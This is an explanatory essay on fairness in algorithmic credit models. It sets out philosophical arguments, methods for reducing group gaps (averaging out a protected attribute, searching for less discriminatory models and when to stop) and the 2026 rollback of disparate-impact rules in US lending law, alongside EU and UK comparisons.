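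Deborah Hellman, a legal philosopher, argues in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018) that treating a person worse because of the effects of an earlier injustice compounds that injustice. Decision-makers therefore have a moral reason not to do this, even when their predictions are right. She had earlier written about insurers that denied cover to women whose partners had beaten them, because abused women cost more to insure. The insurer did not commit the abuse and its forecast may be correct, but denying cover adds to the harm the partner did. A lender does something similar if it charges a family more for having little wealth, when the family has little wealth because banks refused its grandparents a mortgage.

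This argument is hard to apply to individual loans, since a lender cannot tell which of two borrowers has small savings because of past discrimination. It also doesn't settle who should pay. If lenders ignore savings, safer borrowers pay more, and some of them are poor too. A government could instead subsidize or guarantee the loans, which would spread the cost over taxpayers.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues that accurate prediction can benefit disadvantaged groups, and that hiding race from a model can harm them. For example, a missed payment might indicate an 11% chance of default in group A but only 7% in group B, whose members more often miss payments because their wages arrive irregularly. If three-quarters of the borrowers with a missed payment belong to group A, a model that cannot see the group predicts 10% for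 all of them, and the lender charges 14.44% interest. If the model could see the group, the lender would charge the group B borrowers 10.75%.

More accurate models can also widen access. In 2019 the CFPB published results supplied by Upstart, a US online lender, comparing its machine-learning model with a traditional one. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, at interest rates 16% lower on average. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. Because these gains were similar, the ratios between groups' approval rates changed little. Withholding information can also do harm. When employers could no longer ask about criminal records, they called back fewer black applicants relative to white ones.

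The strength of the access argument depends on the proxy. The clothes shop in the earlier example predicted default only because it indicated the group. Lenders could not use it to find the safe borrowers in group B, so group B gained nothing from its use. Rent records and bank balances separate good risks from bad ones within group B, and banning them would hurt its reliable members. But past injustice can also lower a bank balance, so Hellman's argument applies there too. The two positions conflict on inputs like these, and greater accuracy cannot resolve that conflict.

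### Averaging out the protected attribute

A lender that drops an input to remove its proxy effect also loses any real information the input carried. *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a way to keep that information. The firm first trains the model with the protected attribute included, so that the attribute itself accounts for the difference between groups instead of its proxies. It then predicts each person's outcome as if everyone had the average value of the attribute.

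Suppose a city has two equally large groups of borrowers, with 80% of group A living in the north and 80% of group B in the south. A borrower's chance of default is 4%, plus 2 percentage points if she lives in the south, where a factory has closed, and plus 4 points if she belongs to group B, for reasons that don't appear in the lender's files. The last column of the table gives the root mean square error, which is the typical distance between the predicted and true chances of default.

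| What the model uses | Prediction, north | Prediction, south | Average, group A | Average, group B | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group and address | 4% or 8% | 6% or 10% | 4.4% | 9.6% | 0 |
| Address only | 4.8% | 9.2% | 5.7% | 8.3% | 1.6 points |
| Group and address, with the group averaged out | 6% | 8% | 6.4% | 7.6% | 2.0 points |
| Neither | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 2.7 points |

The model that uses only addresses adds 4.4 points for living in the south, more than twice the real effect of 2 points, because people in the south are also more likely to belong to group B. Pope and Sydnor's method adds exactly 2 points. It cuts the gap between the groups from 2.6 points to 1.2 and is more accurate than a model without addresses. The remaining gap exists because a larger share of group B lives near the closed factory.

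Pope and Sydnor illustrated the method by predicting which US unemployment claimants would use up their benefits, and accuracy fell modestly. The method is harder to apply when an input, like the missed payment above, means different things in different groups, because no single estimate of its effect is right for everyone.

The method also costs a competing lender money. In the example, a lender that adopted it would charge northern borrowers 9.57%, while a rival whose model used only addresses could charge them 8.19%. Like a ban on an accurate proxy, the method would last only if every lender had to use it.

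### Searching for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap

A lender may be able to reduce a gap in acceptance rates without losing accuracy. Training a model involves chance, for example in which records the software learns from, so two runs of the same procedure can produce models that predict equally well but accept different people. The lender can train many models, discard the inaccurate ones and keep the one with the smallest gap. Lawyers and computer scientists call this a search for a less discriminatory algorithm. A firm that finds one gives up almost no profit, so its rivals gain little advantage over it.

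*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) measured how much discrimination can be reduced by training many models and choosing among them. The study used three public datasets, on mortgages in New York, incomes and employment, and trained 5,000 models at a time with each of three common methods. The gap in selection rates between white people and others often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy varied by less than 5%. Choosing the model with the smallest gap therefore usually reduced accuracy only slightly. The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where it could reduce accuracy by about 5%.

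Gains at a real lender may be smaller. Hays and colleagues expect models trained on more data to vary less, and they trained theirs on samples of 3,000 records, whereas lenders often have hundreds of thousands or millions. Their mortgage models also learned to predict whether a lender had made the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it. A model therefore counted as accurate if it matched past lenders' decisions, including those of any who were prejudiced, and the results don't establish whether the model with the smallest gap would have been equally profitable.

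An independent monitor spent several years looking for fairer versions of Upstart's lending model. The monitor and the company disagreed about whether an alternative with smaller gaps was accurate enough, and the monitor's final report, published in 2024, did not resolve the disagreement. Two models rarely have identical accuracy, so someone has to decide how small a difference to ignore. A lender that earns a thin margin on millions of loans may care about a difference that an outsider considers noise.

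### Knowing when to stop

A lender can always train one more model in search of a less discriminatory one, and critics of this search complain that nobody has set a limit on it. US regulators have not agreed on a limit either. Hays and colleagues recount that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) stated in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", then in 2023 that some extra cost would not by itself rule out an alternative.

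Hays and colleagues treat this as a problem of deciding when another attempt is no longer worth its cost. The expected gain from one more model is the chance that it beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The lender knows neither number, but it can put an upper limit on each. After t models, the chance that the next one is better is at most

1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

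where δ is the risk, chosen in advance, that this limit turns out to be wrong at any point in the search. The improvement can't be larger than the remaining gap. The lender multiplies the two limits and stops when the result falls below the cost of training a model divided by the value of reducing the gap by one point.

Suppose the best of 60 models has a gap of 10 points and δ is 5%. The chance that the next model is better is then at most 11.3%, so it will reduce the gap by at most 1.13 points on average. If each model costs $10,000 to build and check, and the lender values each point removed at $100,000, it should stop when that limit on the average reduction falls below 0.1 points. If the best gap stays at 10 points, reaching that limit takes 985 models and almost $10 million, although removing the entire gap would be worth only $1 million.

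The limit is cautious because it allows for the possibility that the next model will have no gap at all. A lender that could justify assuming that every usable model has a gap of at least 8 points could stop after about 160 models. In the experiments, the true gain from training another model had shrunk to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and the method typically trained tens of models more than necessary. The extra models added little expense because each cost about $0.00004 to train.

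The lender must also avoid choosing a model that only looks fair by chance. Imagine 60 models that all have a true gap of 10 points, each tested on a separate sample that measures the gap with a standard error of 2 points. The best-looking one will appear to have a gap of about 5.4 points, but its gap in use will still be 10. Testing the chosen model on new applicants would reveal this. Hays and colleagues' guarantee allows for this effect by assuming that chance exaggerates the fairness of later winners at least as much as that of earlier ones.

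Their guarantee covers only repeated runs of one training procedure. A lender could meet it and still miss a better model that used different inputs, such as rent records.

### US credit law after the April 2026 rule

Until 2026, American lenders had a legal reason to do these searches. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognized disparate impact since 1977. Under its official interpretation, a neutral practice that harmed a protected group could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet with less unequal results.

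On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, a rule that took effect on 21 July and removed this standard. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, sets the old and new wording side by side in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The CFPB now holds that the Act does not prohibit neutral practices unless a lender designs or applies a neutral criterion as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected attribute.

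A lender that picks postcodes in order to keep out group B therefore still breaks the law. A lender whose model uses southern postcodes because they predict default in repayment records probably does not, even if they predict default only because they indicate the group. The law is less clear when a lender learns from an audit that the postcode predicts default only for this reason, but keeps using it because it is profitable. Knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it, but a court might treat the decision to keep the postcode as evidence of intent.

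The CFPB bases the change on the text of the Act, which it reads as covering only intentional discrimination. NCLC replies that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected attributes, wording that the Supreme Court had already linked to disparate impact in employment law. It adds that Congress amended the Act several times without objecting to the old interpretation. Under *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, so a borrower can still sue over disparate impact and ask the court to reject the bureau's view.

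Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) filed the first in the federal court for the District of Columbia, arguing among other things that the CFPB exceeded its authority and did not properly answer the more than 60,000 comments it received. NFHA did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. NCLC's lawyers represent the plaintiffs in that case, so its account is not neutral. The first suit was still pending when the second began, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* predicted that litigation could take years.

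The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act against most car dealers, announced on 7 August 2026 that it would also stop bringing disparate impact cases. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the agency argued that such cases exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race. The CFPB's 2013 case against Ally over dealer markups relied on disparate impact, so a regulator bringing the same case now would have to prove that someone intended the racial differences in rates.

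### Where disparate impact still applies

The federal change most affects credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business loans, according to LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that this law covers disparate impact. On 14 January 2026 HUD proposed to repeal its 2013 disparate impact regulations. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) explains that this would leave the courts to develop the standards. Repeal would not undo the 2015 ruling, but lenders and borrowers would have less guidance on what counts as an adequate business reason. In employment, Congress wrote the rules for disparate impact claims into the Civil Rights Act of 1991, so a rejected applicant can still sue over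 a hiring model even if federal agencies will not.

Many states have their own laws, and NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among those with strong ones. NFHA (2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance confirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment. California's legislature has passed a bill to let the state step up enforcement in lending and housing, according to *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026). A national lender may therefore need to justify its model in one state and not in the next. This weakens the rule as a remedy for accurate proxies, although lenders under looser rules can undercut others only where they compete for the same borrowers.

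The European Union regulates the system as well as the outcome. Its AI Act classifies software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection, and does the same for software that selects job applicants. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. A lender must assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. The Act does not specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Anti-discrimination law governs that question, and it may require a European lender to justify a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage.

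### The "market forces" defence

A firm that treats groups unequally may argue that competition leaves it no choice. British judges have considered this defence in equal pay cases. North Yorkshire County Council cut the wages of its school dinner ladies to compete for a catering contract against private firms that paid women less. In 1995 the House of Lords held that this did not justify the lower pay. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Newcastle Upon Tyne NHS Hospitals Trust v Armstrong & Ors* applied the same reasoning to a hospital trust that had matched market rates, knowing that factors peculiar to women had depressed those rates. The tribunal accepted that the trust's pay was therefore tainted by sex.

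The defence can succeed. As Thompsons Solicitors' *Armstrong and ors v Newcastle upon Tyne NHS Hospital Trust* explains, the Court of Appeal had ruled that a market rate is not discriminatory merely because most of the people doing the job are women. A claimant has to show "something more", which the appeal tribunal took to mean that the employer knew the market rate for women was lower and was willing to take advantage of it.

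In a more recent case, described in HSF Kramer's *UK market forces equal pay claims*, a retailer paid its warehouse staff more than its shop staff, who were more often women. The employment tribunal found that the retailer's real aim was to keep labour costs down, although it could have afforded to pay the shop staff more, and that saving money alone cannot justify unequal pay. Other tribunals do not have to follow this first-level decision.

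US courts have distinguished equal work from different jobs of equal value. In *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974), the Supreme Court refused to let an employer pay women less than men for equal work because women would accept less. But in 1985, a federal appeals court allowed the state of Washington to pay market rates, even though these were lower for mostly female jobs than for different, mostly male jobs the state had rated as equally valuable.

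The British test is harder to apply when a model sets wages, because the model could learn that women accept lower offers without any manager knowing. If an audit revealed the pattern and managers kept the model anyway, the firm's legal position would probably worsen. This gives managers a reason not to commission an audit, so a test based on knowledge works better where the law also requires firms to check their models.

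### Rules that hide the attribute and corrections that need it

A lender can use a protected attribute to decide on an application, to train a model that will not use it later, or to check the results. US law forbids the first use, which is why the online platform could not correct its errors by adding race and sex to its model. For loans other than mortgages, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race, except to test their own compliance. The 2026 rule left these provisions unchanged. Most lenders therefore have no reliable data for Pope and Sydnor's method, and have to guess applicants' race from names and addresses when they look for racial gaps.

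A lender that does have the data faces a further legal risk. Suppose it trains 60 equally accurate models and picks the one with the smallest racial gap. The chosen model treats two applicants with the same file alike, whatever their race. But the lender chose it because of its effect on racial groups, and a rejected applicant whom another model would have accepted might claim that this choice was disparate treatment.

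The closest precedent is an employment case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had discriminated when it threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few black candidates had passed. The city could have justified the decision only with strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Court also indicated that an employer may consider race when it designs a test, before anyone takes it. By analogy, a lender faces less legal risk if it compares models before using any of them than if it replaces one after seeing whom it rejected. If the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, however, a lender can no longer argue that it changed a model to avoid such liability under that Act.

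The 2026 rule also restricts test lending. A lottery among refused applicants needs no data on race, but if group B makes up a tenth of them, only about 20 of every 200 test loans go to its members. With 20 loans, the lender can measure a default rate of 5% only to within about 10 percentage points. To measure the rate more precisely, it would have to lend to more members of group B than of group A, which means choosing borrowers by group.

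US law used to offer a way to do this. Special purpose credit programmes let lenders extend credit to a class of people who probably would not get it under the lender's usual standards, or would get it on worse terms. Lenders could define that class by race or sex. Under the new rule, for-profit lenders may no longer define it by race, colour, national origin or sex. The rule did not change the requirements for non-profit programmes. In August 2026 seven federal agencies also withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged special purpose credit programmes (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

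The EU's AI Act resolves part of this conflict differently, by letting developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias when other data would not be enough. They must protect the data, keep it from third parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A European developer could therefore have a legal basis for using Pope and Sydnor's method to train a credit model. The developer would still have to obtain the data, and European banks rarely ask their customers about ethnic origin.
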